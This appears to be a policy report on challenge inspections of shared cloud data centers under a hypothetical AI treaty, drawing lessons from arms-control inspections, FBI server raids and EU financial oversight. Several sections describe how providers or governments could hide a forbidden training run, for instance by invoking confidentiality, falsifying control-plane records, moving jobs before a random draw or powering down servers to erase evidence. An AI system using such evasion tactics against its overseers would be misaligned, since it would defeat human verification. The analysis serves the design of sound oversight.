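The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. Governments negotiated for more than six years, until 2001, over a protocol to strengthen compliance. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), whose members developed over 90% of new medicines, supported this goal but worried about how it would be carried out. In *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests*, Woollett (1998) listed the companies' main fears as the loss of business secrets, undeserved damage to their reputations and expensive new regulation.

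PhRMA later set out its position in a joint article with the Federation of American Scientists, a group that wanted stronger inspections. In *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000), both sides accepted annual declarations and challenge investigations but disagreed about visits to sites that nobody had accused of a violation. The scientists thought these visits were essential, while the companies thought their value didn't justify the risk. A note printed with the article quotes an American bill, which estimated that losing one bacterial strain during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. Like a bacterial strain, a set of model weights is easy to copy and can represent years of investment.

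The industry therefore opposed only some inspections, and it accepted the kind that an AI agreement would use in a shared region, but with conditions. Both groups wanted the site's managers, not government officials, to decide what inspectors could see, and they wanted everyone taking part to sign a confidentiality agreement. In a cloud region, the first condition would let a company that earns money from the suspected tenant decide what inspectors could see.

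The United States rejected the whole protocol on July 25, 2001. In a statement included in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that a plant's capacity reveals its market and likely profit, and that the arrangement of its equipment can reveal how it works more efficiently than its rivals. Companies would have to hide a great deal, which could itself look suspicious, and inspectors might still infer what they hid. A competitor could also make a false accusation that a company could disprove only by giving up secrets, and by then its business might already have suffered.

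It is hard to say how far the drug companies caused this decision. BioCentury's *Bush revisits biowarfare treaty* (2001) reported that their fear of industrial espionage prompted the withdrawal. Mahley also gave other reasons, including the risk to American biodefense programs and his belief that the inspections wouldn't catch cheats. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the rejection a huge mistake based on illogical assessments.

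His argument about detection applies less well to large AI sites. He estimated that the United States alone had thousands of relevant biological facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, but that only a limited number of recognizable plants made the ingredients of chemical weapons. The biggest AI data centers are more like the chemical plants. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that international rules for the most advanced AI could focus on five to ten companies. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would cover many more sites. But the argument about secrets applies to the large sites too, because counting racks reveals a cloud provider's capacity much as touring a factory reveals a drug company's.

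### Inspectors as spies

The fear that foreign inspectors will spy has a precedent. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) went into Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War to verify the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq hid evidence from the inspectors, who began to listen in on the security units they thought were moving it. According to TIME, they first carried scanners in backpacks. In March 1998, American military intelligence agents entered Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team and installed automatic listening devices, which sent what they picked up to the US National Security Agency.

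American officials told the magazine that they had never misused the inspectorate, but conceded that the devices had recorded information that could help track Saddam Hussein's security team and identify possible bombing targets. The Clinton administration also confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept the security services' coded radio messages (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, 1999).

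A second operation is less certain. In March 1999 the Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and had used them to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications. Springer explained that this operation, unlike the first, had nothing to do with UNSCOM's task and took place without its knowledge. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quoted a White House spokesman who said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but wouldn't comment on whether UNSCOM had been told. The first operation, which is confirmed, is enough to support the objection, because the same devices served both the inspectors and an intelligence agency.

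Arms Control Today judged in early 1999 that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. That December, the Security Council voted 11 to none, with four abstentions, to replace UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC (United Nations, *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq*, 1999). Britain's later inquiry into the Iraq war linked the decision to allegations that UNSCOM had been biased and that Western agencies had used it for spying (*Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*).

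An expert panel recommended sensible reforms in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999). Governments could give intelligence to the inspectors but should get none back. The UN should employ more of the staff directly instead of borrowing them from governments, and should buy its monitoring technology independently. An AI inspectorate could adopt all of these reforms, but it would have trouble finding staff, since most people who understand large AI clusters work for the companies and governments that would gain the most from seeing inside them.

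Secrecy rules also need to cover everyone who enters. Under the chemical convention, the confidentiality rules for inspectors don't apply to the requesting state's observer, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). The host state can limit where the observer goes. Its officials also classify records before inspectors read them, and the records normally stay on site. These rules control paper and files, but inspectors may still remember numbers they read.

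A government that wants to spy on a shared data center has ways in other than inspections. Shah and Feldman warn that a tenant or a maintenance technician with regular access could plant a device or replace a component with an altered one. An inspector under escort for 84 hours has fewer opportunities than a contractor who comes every week. This is a fair reply to concerns about inspectors spying in colocation buildings, where tenants and their technicians come and go, but a weaker one for a hyperscaler's own halls, which customers don't normally enter. Inspectors would also have a legal right to request records that a spy posing as a tenant would never see.

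The espionage objection is therefore harder to answer than those based on contracts or privacy law. Legislation that permits disclosure, or a fund that compensates for leaks, would not reassure a government that thinks the inspectors' employer wants its companies' models. Cankaya suggests mixed teams whose members watch each other, and a system that discloses only information the two sides agreed on in advance. Belfield proposes anonymous usage reports, including a check that would tell an auditor whether a chip was in use without revealing anything about its work. Restricting what inspectors can see would limit what a spy among them could learn.

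### When confidentiality is an excuse

A government hiding something could raise all these objections too, and inspectors couldn't easily tell which claims were true. It could even register the forbidden job in the name of a clinic or ministry and refuse access on that tenant's behalf. Government work is the best cover, because the host can say that even explaining the objection would reveal a secret.

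Mahley admitted in 2001 that some of the conditions the United States needed for constitutional reasons would "theoretically allow abuse". He thought any abuse would be obvious to an objective observer. That seems optimistic for a cloud region, because honest and dishonest providers would both refuse to open a customer's storage and give the same reasons.

The chemical convention deals with this by requiring a host that shields something to make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it has no connection with the suspected violation. Under a similar rule in an AI agreement, a claim of confidentiality could change how inspectors check a server but couldn't exempt it from checking. Negotiators could also list in advance what every provider will shield in every inspection, such as customers' names and the contents of storage. Inspectors could then infer nothing about guilt from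 the shielding, which would meet Mahley's worry about innocent companies. A guilty company would not gain by covering something on the list or refusing to shut off a machine, since the host would still have to account for that machine.

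## What happened when authorities entered shared data centers before?

Nobody has inspected a cloud region under an AI agreement, but authorities have entered shared data centers for other reasons. In three American criminal cases between 2009 and 2012, people who were not suspects lost servers or files. Some worried about who might read their data, but their more urgent problem was that they couldn't work without it. Financial supervisors in the European Union have since gained the right to enter shared data centers under much gentler rules.

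### Dallas, 2009

In early 2009 the FBI was investigating companies that carried phone calls over the internet. AT&T and Verizon accused them of stealing millions of minutes of calls, according to an affidavit that Data Center Knowledge summarized. Some kept their equipment in Dallas, in space leased by Crydon. Agents raided Crydon's facility on March 12 and Core IP Networks' shared data center, also in Dallas, on April 2.

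FBI agents with a search warrant appear to have taken every server in the Core IP facility, Miller (2009) reported the next day in *FBI Seizes Servers at Dallas Data Center*. About 50 businesses kept equipment there. Some of Core IP's customers were phone companies, and its chief executive, Matthew Simpson, said some of their subscribers could no longer reach emergency services. Crydon's owner said his own data center had housed more than 300 customers.

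One of the 50 businesses was Liquid Motors, which managed inventories for car dealers. It sued the FBI on the day of the raid. In its court filing, quoted in *When the FBI Raids a Data Center*, the company complained that agents had taken all its servers and backup tapes even though the warrant wasn't meant for its property. A federal court refused to order the FBI to return the servers (Zetter, 2009, *Company Caught in Texas Data Center Raid Loses Suit Against FBI*).

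An FBI spokesman defended the raids to Zetter by pointing out that a judge had signed the warrant. The warrant authorized the search, but it doesn't explain why the FBI took so much. Part of the reason may be how the servers were housed. According to *When the FBI Raids a Data Center*, the servers the FBI wanted were allegedly in one numbered cabinet, and press reports placed dozens of other businesses' systems in the same cabinet, so even a warrant limited to that cabinet would have covered them.

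The FBI's affidavit named Core IP and Simpson, which also gave the FBI a reason not to ask the provider for help. Simpson denied any wrongdoing and said the investigation concerned a former customer that had no equipment in the building. In January 2010, *Nineteen indicted in massive cybercrime conspiracy* (2010) reported that bloggers had taken him for an innocent businessman.

An AI inspection could go wrong in the same way. If inspectors suspect that the provider is helping to hide the job, they can't rely on the control plane's records to tell tenants apart, and any server in the building could be running part of it. Unrelated tenants are therefore safest when inspectors have an independent reason to believe the provider.

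### Virginia, 2011

According to Kopytoff's *F.B.I. Seizes Web Servers, Knocking Sites Offline* (2011), the FBI raided a hosting facility in Reston, Virginia, at 1:15 a.m. on June 21, 2011. The Swiss company DigitalOne leased space there for some of its servers. In the Los Angeles Times' *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites* (2011), DigitalOne's chief executive said that at least 120 companies had lost their websites and that the sites were still down 35 hours later. He said agents wanted one client's servers but also took "tens" of servers belonging to others. Most of his customers were hosting companies with hundreds or thousands of smaller customers, so the raid may have affected far more than 120 businesses.

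Accounts differ on what the FBI wanted. The Next Web's *The F.B.I. confiscated an Instapaper server in an unrelated raid* (2011) repeated a New York Times report, attributed to an unnamed source, that the target was the hacking group Lulz Security. MuckRock's *Instapaper raid*, a public-records request, linked the seizure to Operation Trident Tribunal, a crackdown on sellers of fake antivirus software. The FBI announced that the operation had seized 22 servers in the United States and 25 abroad. It did not respond when the New York Times asked about the raid.

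In an email quoted in Daring Fireball's *FBI Seizes Web Servers, Knocking Sites* (2011), an employee of the hosting company DigitalOne told a client that agents had taken three enclosures of equipment, "possibly including your server", and that the company had no way to check. A few days later DigitalOne gave a smaller figure of one enclosure with 16 blade servers, which are thin servers that share the enclosure's power and network connections. Taking the whole enclosure is quicker than working out which of the 16 servers belongs to the suspect.

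Modern AI hardware makes this problem worse. If inspectors disconnected a GB200 NVL72 rack to secure evidence, they would stop the work of every tenant using its 72 chips.

The raid affected two small web services that were not its targets. Pinboard, a bookmarking site, lost its main database server for about a day. It was offline for several hours and ran with reduced features for about four days, according to Pinboard's *FAQ About The Recent FBI Raid* (2011). It lost no bookmarks because a second server held a complete copy. Marco Arment, who ran the reading service Instapaper, at first believed that the FBI had nearly all of his users' data and part of his program code, and he didn't expect to get an explanation. DigitalOne then told him that the agents had apparently left the hard drives behind, according to Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid*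 (2011).

Arment's worry about his data was probably unfounded, but for several days he had no way to find out. An AI inspectorate could spare tenants this uncertainty by giving the provider an itemized receipt for everything it copied or removed. The provider could then tell each affected customer what had happened once secrecy was no longer needed.

Cloud customers today are often in Pinboard's position, with copies of their data in a second availability zone. A hospital that has planned for the failure of one building can probably keep running if an inspector disconnects a rack. An AI developer is less likely to have a spare pod, so stopping its machines would usually stop its work.

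### Megaupload's users, from 2012

In January 2012, American authorities shut down Megaupload, a file storage and sharing site, and charged its operators with copyright crimes. The site was among the world's 100 most popular and reportedly had 150 million registered users, according to Techdirt's *Megaupload User Asks Court To Return The Legitimate Files He Uploaded*. Megaupload leased 1,103 of its servers from Carpathia, an American hosting company.

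This search was more restrained than the earlier two. In a court filing that June, the US government (2012) said its agents spent about a week on the premises, copied some data from the servers and left without keeping any of the machines. The search still cut millions of people off from their files, because the service they had used to reach those files was gone.

Kyle Goodwin ran a small business filming high school sports in Ohio. He kept his videos on a hard drive and on a paid Megaupload account, and he had lost his other copies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, went to court to help him get the videos back. By then, EFF reported, the government had told Carpathia that it was free to delete everything on the servers. Instead of deleting the data, Carpathia asked the court for a procedure that would let customers collect their files first.

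At a hearing on April 13, 2012, the judge told all sides to negotiate a way to preserve the data and let innocent users retrieve it, according to a later motion by EFF. The talks failed. In its June filing, the government said it had none of Goodwin's property and didn't object to his having access to the servers, but argued that the court had no justification for making anyone pay for the return of his files. In October, EFF (2012) replied that the government had taken no steps to protect innocent users, either by limiting the seizure or by helping them retrieve their data afterwards.

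Four years later, the court still hadn't ruled on Goodwin's motion and the files remained inaccessible, according to TorrentFreak's *Megaupload user fears complete data loss, asks court for help* (2016). Carpathia's new owner warned that the old disk drives were likely to fail at a high rate.

The dispute shows, first, that an inspection that freezes only the suspected tenant's machines can still harm that tenant's customers. In the invented region, a hold on the suspect's 512 servers would leave the other 299 tenants alone, but if a bank's call center used some of those servers to answer questions, the bank would lose that service. Before the hold began, the inspected state and the provider would need to know which of the suspect's services other people depended on. The provider might have to move those services to other machines after preserving the evidence.

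The other lesson is that the parties should agree beforehand on who pays. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, keeping the suspect's 4,096 chips idle for the eight days that the chemical rules allow for access and inspection would cost about $1.6 million. In the Megaupload case, nobody had agreed on who would pay, and the bystanders' property sat on aging disks even though every party was willing, in principle, to let them have it. The courts were no substitute for such an agreement, since they quickly refused Liquid Motors and gave Goodwin no decision.

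These raids are an imperfect guide to inspections. Police collect evidence for a criminal trial and may want the original machines, whereas inspectors have to support a finding in a report and might accept copies. The hosts were also small companies, unlike a hyperscaler, which has its own lawyers and a control plane that can produce one customer's records on demand. Much of the public account of the 2009 and 2011 raids comes from angry hosts and their customers.

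### How banks audit a building they share

Banks run payments and customer accounts in commercial clouds, so a failure at one provider could disrupt many banks at once. Their supervisors want to know that the provider is well run, and European rules require banks' contracts with the provider to let supervisors check this.

The European Banking Authority, the EU agency that writes common standards for bank supervisors, issued guidelines on outsourcing in 2019. They required a bank that moved an important function to an outside provider to secure rights of access and audit for itself and its supervisor. In what the guidelines called multi-client environments, where the provider serves other customers from the same systems, the bank's auditors had to avoid or reduce any risk to those customers, including slower service, loss of access to data and breaches of confidentiality.

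A commentator quoted by Computer Weekly said Amazon, Google and Microsoft "would just not accept" unfettered access to virtually everything. The European Banking Authority (EBA) therefore allowed two substitutes for a bank's own visit.

In a pooled audit, several customers of the same provider appoint one team to inspect on behalf of them all. If 40 banks each sent auditors to a data center once a year, it would have visitors in most weeks. A pooled audit replaces those 40 visits with one, so only one team sees the inside of the building. The banks have to agree on what the team will examine.

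The second substitute is a certificate or report from an independent auditor hired by the provider. The auditor checks the provider's security against a published standard, and every bank can use the result. Pinsent Masons' *Audit rights in outsourcing* warned that relying on it is less straightforward than it looks. According to the law firm's account of a 2018 draft of the guidelines, a bank had to be able to ask for the certificate to cover further systems, within reason, and had to keep the right to carry out its own audit. The firm noted that the draft set no number for requests to extend the certificate.

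Supervisors got stronger access rights than banks did. Pinsent Masons reported in *EBA backs 'pooled audits' for banks in new cloud outsourcing guidance* that an earlier draft on cloud outsourcing let banks go without an independent right to audit the provider's premises, but still required their contracts to promise national regulators "full access". Providers accepted this with little visible protest, presumably because they wanted banks as customers.

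The EBA replaced the 2019 guidelines on September 18, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026), the new ones cover services other than information technology and leave cloud computing to the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025. Like the 2019 guidelines, DORA addresses the effect of audits on other clients. Under its Article 30, contracts for important functions must give the bank and its supervisor inspection rights, but must also let the parties agree on a different level of assurance if an audit would affect other clients' rights. An AI agreement could use a similar clause, as long as the inspected side couldn't use it to leave a suspicion unresolved.

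### Direct oversight of the hyperscalers

DORA also lets EU authorities supervise the most important technology providers directly rather than through a bank. Three agencies share the work, one each for banking, insurance and securities markets. On November 18, 2025, they published a list of 19 critical providers, drawn from registers of financial companies' contracts (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025)). According to PwC Legal, the list includes the European subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. It also includes two colocation companies, Equinix and InterXion.

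According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Guide on oversight activities* (2025), overseers can demand documents, open an investigation or inspect any of the provider's business premises, including data centers. During an inspection, they can gather information on the systems, networks, devices and data that help deliver services to financial companies, and they can seal rooms and records for as long as they need. The provider must cooperate or face periodic fines.

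The framework doesn't cover issues concerning services for customers outside the financial sector, so a hospital or a games company on the same campus is outside the overseers' remit. Before the overseers adopt a recommendation, the provider has 30 days to show how it would affect these customers and to propose ways to reduce any harm. The customers have no direct say in this process, and the provider may care more about some of them than about others.

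The process is slow by design. The overseers assess each provider's risks every year and share an annual plan with it that includes the year's main inspections. A written decision then names the inspectors, the subject and the starting date, and the provider normally gets reasonable notice. The overseers issue non-binding recommendations within three months of finishing, and the provider has another 60 days to say whether it will follow them. If a provider refuses without good reason, the overseers must name it publicly, and as a last resort national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service.

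The overseers can skip the notice in an emergency or if a warning would make the inspection less effective. European law therefore already allows an unannounced visit to a hyperscaler's data center, though the visit would be meant to protect banks and EU authorities would send the inspectors.

It is harder to tell how well this works in practice. The European Supervisory Authorities (2025) planned the first full oversight cycle for 2026, and PwC Legal expected it to include initial examinations and recommendations. It is unclear whether any of those examinations has involved entering a data center. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials discussed extending the regime to specialist AI developers. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reported that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which are not on the list, would probably qualify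 in future, and that some AI companies had shown interest in joining. DORA is good evidence that hyperscalers will operate under a law that lets officials into their buildings, but not yet that those officials can find something a provider wants to hide.

### What a challenge inspection would have to do without

Financial oversight runs smoothly on paper because it starts from favorable conditions, most of which would be missing in a challenge inspection.

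| | Financial oversight under DORA | Challenge inspection of a cloud region |
|---|---|---|
| Advance agreement | EU law, plus contracts that banks and providers sign before any visit | A treaty between governments; providers and tenants are not parties |
| Notice | Usually months, through the annual plan | 24 hours to open the site in MIRI's draft |
| Provider's interest | Keeping its financial customers | May include protecting a large customer or obeying its own government |
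| Question | Does the provider manage its risks well? | Did particular machines do forbidden work? |
| Cost of delay | A weakness stays open for longer | Evidence disappears, or the job finishes |

The lack of advance agreement is the easiest gap to fill, through national laws and matching terms in providers' contracts. The contracts worked in finance because a cloud company that turned auditors away could lose its bank customers. A treaty wouldn't bring that commercial pressure, but governments could create some of their own, for example by allowing advanced chips to be sold only to providers that accept inspections.

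Short notice is a bigger difference, because training runs can finish quickly. A DORA overseer might wait about five months after an inspection for the provider's answer to the recommendations. In that time, the 4,096 chips in the invented region could complete about 50 training runs at the 10^24 limit, one after another. The overseers' power to seal rooms and records is a useful model for the first hours, provided the seal also covers the control plane.

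The provider's cooperation matters even more, because supervisors depend on its staff to explain what they see. Supervisors check whether the provider's reports are reliable, but they can reasonably expect most answers to be honest, since a large cloud company has more to lose from lying to its supervisor than from admitting a weak procedure. An AI inspector might be asking the same company to expose its most valuable tenant, or a project of the government that licenses it. The company may then keep its honest staff away from the inspectors.

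Bank supervisors and challenge inspectors also need different information. A bank supervisor wants to know whether the provider installs security updates promptly or could recover from a fire. The evidence consists of policies, test results and interviews about the provider, so inspectors seldom need to look at a customer's work. If they make a mistake, the next year's inspectors can correct it. A challenge inspector needs to know what one tenant's chips did in a particular week. Certification cannot establish this, because an auditor could correctly certify that a provider isolates its tenants well while one of them is training a forbidden model.

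Routine audits before any dispute could still help. A team working for all the governments in an agreement could visit a region every few months and compare the control plane's records with the racks. It could pick 50 servers at random, ask the provider who was renting each one, and check the answers against network connections and billing codes without learning any customer's name. If a provider passed for several years, inspectors would have grounds to believe its map of the building in a crisis, which the FBI lacked in Dallas. Audits would work less well against a provider that had planned its deception from the start, because it could keep consistent false records for both auditors and inspectors.

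DORA is weakest outside the EU, where a challenge inspection might matter most. The overseers can inspect a site there only if the provider consents and the country's authorities don't object. If either refuses, the overseers must work from whatever documents they have and explain what they couldn't check. Even before any inspection, Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported that the regulators' control over cloud providers could prove limited. The overseers' one remaining strong means of pressure is that European banks might have to leave the provider. A government that used its veto under MIRI's draft to protect a forbidden project wouldn't face this pressure, because it would lose no customers.

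## What does managed access allow in chemical and nuclear inspections, and does it work in a server hall?

Bank supervisors can usually expect honest answers from the companies they visit, but arms inspectors have to consider that the host government may be hiding a weapons program. The government may also have secrets unrelated to the inspection, and the chemical weapons rules on managed access list measures it may use to protect them. Several of these measures would protect customers in a server hall with few drawbacks, but one of them, switching off computers, could destroy the evidence.

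### A right that nobody has used

No real dispute has tested these rules. According to the OPCW, as of July 2025 no state had used either the challenge inspection or the chemical convention's separate procedure for investigating an alleged attack.

That still seems to be true in late 2026, although Sudan's army faces allegations, which Sudan denies, that it used chlorine in the country's civil war. The UK government's *Statement to the 109th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* noted that Chad, Mauritania, Benin and Guinea-Bissau had sent Sudan requests under Article IX, which also provides for challenge inspections. Sudan responded, so these were probably requests for clarification, a milder step in which one state asks another to explain itself. At the end of November 2026, the Executive Council was still facing calls for clarification and an investigation, according to allAfrica's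 *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). Experts consulted by the Washington Post said that a definite answer would require access to sites and witnesses, which a challenge inspection is meant to provide. Only a member state can request one, and the OPCW's staff cannot start any investigation themselves, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

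By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Cuba had accused the United States, but neither accuser had asked for an inspection. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, listed some likely reasons: political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear of a retaliatory request. Governments would probably be just as reluctant to request inspections under an AI agreement. If the United States demanded entry to a cloud region in China, it could expect a Chinese request to enter one in Virginia soon afterwards.

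Some members have also neglected practical arrangements. As of May 2025, 51 states had not told the OPCW where an inspection team should enter the country, and 107 had given it no information about the radio frequencies inspectors could use. These gaps could delay a team before any dispute over confidential information began.

The evidence about managed access therefore comes from exercises. By 2002, at least eight countries, including Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, had held trial challenge inspections with teams of about ten people. In May of that year, 28 experts met in Washington to work through a larger, fictional case. The United States suspects a country called Erehwon of making chemical weapons at a fertilizer and herbicide complex, and 30 inspectors visit the site.

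### What each side owes the other

Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, which is on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires the host to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. The host may take measures to protect national security, but it may not use any of these exceptions to conceal a violation.

In a cloud region, this duty has a technical limit. An inspector with full access to a chemical reactor can follow the pipes and take a sample, but one with full access to a server sees only the hardware, not the contents of a customer's memory, which even Amazon's own staff can't read. Even if a government orders a provider to open every room, inspectors may not get the facts they need. The two sides would have to negotiate access to particular pieces of information as well as to particular rooms.

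Inspectors must use only the methods they need to clarify the suspicion, and they should begin with the least intrusive ones where possible. This order makes sense when the evidence will still be there later. A drum of nerve agent will remain while inspectors read the plant's delivery records, but a training job can finish or crash, and its memory can be overwritten. In a server hall, the provider should therefore freeze the suspected machines and records first. Inspectors could then start with general questions and ask for more detail only if the answers didn't settle the matter.

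The inspectors may not seek or record information clearly unrelated to the suspicion, and they may not keep material that proves irrelevant. This is the most useful rule in Part X for unrelated tenants, but it is harder to apply to data than to paper. The host can check that an inspector has returned an irrelevant invoice, but a copied disk may contain thousands of irrelevant files, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. An AI agreement would therefore need to prevent such copying.

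### The shielding measures in a server hall

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the host to remove sensitive papers from offices and to shroud equipment. A provider could likewise remove or cover customers' names on rack labels, work orders and screens. Covering the racks would also hide custom hardware from competitors. Inspectors would lose little, because the outside of a server doesn't show what it is computing, and they could still count the racks, follow the main cables and check the power supply.

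Covering an air-cooled rack with a sheet could make it overheat, because four H100 servers in a rack can give off around 40 kilowatts of heat. Screens along the aisle or opaque doors that let air through would be safer. Inspectors would also need to check that a covered rack didn't contain undeclared AI servers. The convention suggests that a host can answer such doubts by partly lifting a cover or letting inspectors look in from a doorway. That would work here, because inspectors can tell AI chips from storage disks by looking briefly inside a server. They couldn't tell from this whether the chips had been training a model or running one.

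Managed access also lets the host log off computers and turn off devices that display data. At a chemical plant, logging off an office computer doesn't change what is in the tanks, but in a server hall the computers are what the inspectors have come to examine. Logging off the staff's consoles would hide customers' names without harming the inspection. Cutting power to a suspected server, however, would erase its working memory, usually within seconds, including the running program and the current state of the model. A saved copy might survive on a storage machine, but inspectors could read it only if someone was willing to provide the decryption key. An AI agreement could let the host switch off any screen but forbid it to shut down a suspected server before preserving the evidence.

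The host may also restrict chemical analysis to checking a sample for chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products. "Blinding" software on the inspectors' equipment hides the rest of the result because it might reveal a company's secret recipe. Tucker described five levels of blinding. At the highest, the software reports only whether the sample contains a chemical from the most dangerous list, without naming it. The chemist can't tell whether the match was exact or partial, or even whether the machine was working. The team needs a second machine to change levels.

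The equivalent in a server hall would be a program that answered one agreed question, such as whether a group of chips had carried out more than 10^24 training operations. Blinding software doesn't report a new nerve agent that is missing from the lists, and a test for known training methods could similarly miss a new method. Negotiators could reduce the risk of missing a new method by agreeing beforehand on a series of more detailed questions, with a rule for when inspectors may move to the next.

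The experts in Washington preferred to drop the blinding and run the full analysis in front of the host. Watching the analysis reassures a chemical company that the inspectors aren't testing for anything else. It would do less for a cloud provider's customers, because an inspector who reads a hospital's records exposes them just as much when the provider is watching.

### Choosing at random

Random selective access limits inspectors to a set number of buildings, rooms or objects, which they choose. The choice must be unpredictable so that the host can't clear out the chosen places beforehand. Erehwon uses this rule to protect a research laboratory with 15 rooms. The inspectors pick five by room number, and all five are empty. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area along another corridor, but the hosts refuse to open it because the inspectors hadn't picked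 it.

The laboratory's secrets are safe, but if one room had contained a weapons laboratory, the inspectors would have missed it two times out of three. Several experts thought the team should have walked through the building with the doors open before choosing five rooms to examine closely. They considered random choice most effective for places that look the same and have the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers.

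Rows of identical servers fit that description better than laboratories do. The table shows the chance of finding at least one server used by a hidden job in the invented region of 3,000 servers, assuming that opening such a server reveals the job.

| Servers running the hidden job | 10 opened | 50 opened | 180 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (the suspected job) | 85% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 49 (reaches 10^24 operations in about 30 days) | 15% | 56% | 95% |
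| 8 (reaches it in about six months) | 3% | 13% | 39% |

Random selection easily finds a large job but could miss a small one. To have a 95% chance of catching the 49-server job, inspectors would have to open about 180 servers. About 177 of those would be running other work, possibly for more than 100 tenants. The method limits how many customers the inspectors affect, but it doesn't protect those whose servers they open. It would be much more attractive if the test on each server revealed almost nothing about lawful work.

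Timing matters more in a server hall than with bunkers, because a provider that can move jobs after the inspectors announce their choice can empty the chosen servers before the inspection. The control plane would have to record where every job was before the draw, and inspectors would have to check the chosen servers against that record.

In exceptional cases, the host may admit only one inspector to part of a site. Tucker gave the example of a pilot plant where most of the team waits at the door while one member walks through. This could help in a data hall, since one person would remember fewer details of a custom server than a full team would. It wouldn't help if that person could copy data, because one inspector is enough to steal a set of model weights. Sending in one person also conflicts with Cankaya's suggestion of mixed teams whose members watch each other, so it suits a quick check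 for undeclared machines better than work at a console.

### What the practice inspections taught

John Walker, of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, told the workshop that British officials had found in their own trials that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. He advised hosts to prepare carefully, be open wherever they had no specific secret to protect, and look up an answer rather than guess. He also warned them against being too helpful, because when hosts in the trials seemed too eager, inspectors suspected that they were being led. A cloud provider that prepared a polished tour of the suspected racks might raise the same suspicion.

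Walker also advised inspectors to follow audit trails and look for anomalies, and hosts to use paperwork that domestic law already requires. This works well in a cloud region too, because the provider keeps bills, purchase orders, maintenance tickets and power records, and a false account of a large job would have to match all of them. But the OPCW didn't recruit experts in forensic computing. Its teams could examine a hard disk only as far as their skills allowed, and the host could limit their access to computer records. The OPCW also kept digital cameras off its list of approved equipment because digital pictures were too easy to alter. Nearly all the evidence in a cloud region would be digital, so an AI inspectorate would need expertise in forensic computing.

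The experts warned against treating managed access as a "panacea". The host asks for it and gets most of the benefit, while the inspectors tend to become more suspicious with each restriction. The inspectors can refuse a restriction, but arguing about it uses up some of their 84 hours. In the scenario, Erehwon also sends all its workers home, supposedly so that the inspectors can move more freely. The inspectors then lose time getting into several buildings because the keys are hard to find. A cloud provider could cause a similar delay if it couldn't reach the engineers who understand its control plane.

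Inspectors in Erehwon get some access to every building. The hosts won't let them sample what appear to be drums of chemical waste, and offer water from the treatment plant instead. Tests of the water find nothing, and the team leaves with unanswered questions. Erehwon then declares the inspection frivolous and demands compensation. The hosts had a duty to offer "alternative means", but what they offered could not settle the question. An AI agreement would need a rule for this outcome. The rule could, for example, keep an inspection open until the host has accounted for every machine it shielded, or require the suspected job to stay stopped until then.

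### Three nuclear arrangements

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has dealt with a similar conflict at centrifuge plants. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope needed for a chain reaction. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending partly on how the pipes connect them. Inspectors need to see the pipes, but the design of the centrifuges is a commercial secret that could also help other countries build a bomb.

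In the early 1980s, countries with centrifuge technology agreed on a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, called limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors may ask to enter the centrifuge halls without warning a limited number of times a year, and the operator must let them in within two hours. They follow an agreed route and look for changes to the equipment. Two hours gives the operator time to cover sensitive parts but not to rebuild the pipework. Nobody has to accuse the plant of anything, so a visit doesn't damage its reputation.

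A provider can stop a training job and clear the machines in minutes, so two hours' notice would be far too long to preserve evidence of what they were computing. Infrequent visits would also miss short jobs. With 12 surprise visits a year, the chance that any fell during a particular three-day run would be less than one in ten. The arrangement is much better suited to checking a data center's wiring. If an agreement limited the speed of the links between groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart propose, a provider that had secretly added faster cables to hundreds of servers would struggle to remove them all in two hours.

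The IAEA's 1997 model Additional Protocol gives inspectors access to more places than older nuclear agreements did. Its Article 7 allows managed access to stop the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons, to meet safety and security requirements, or to protect commercially sensitive information. These arrangements must still let the IAEA do what it needs to give credible assurance that a place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

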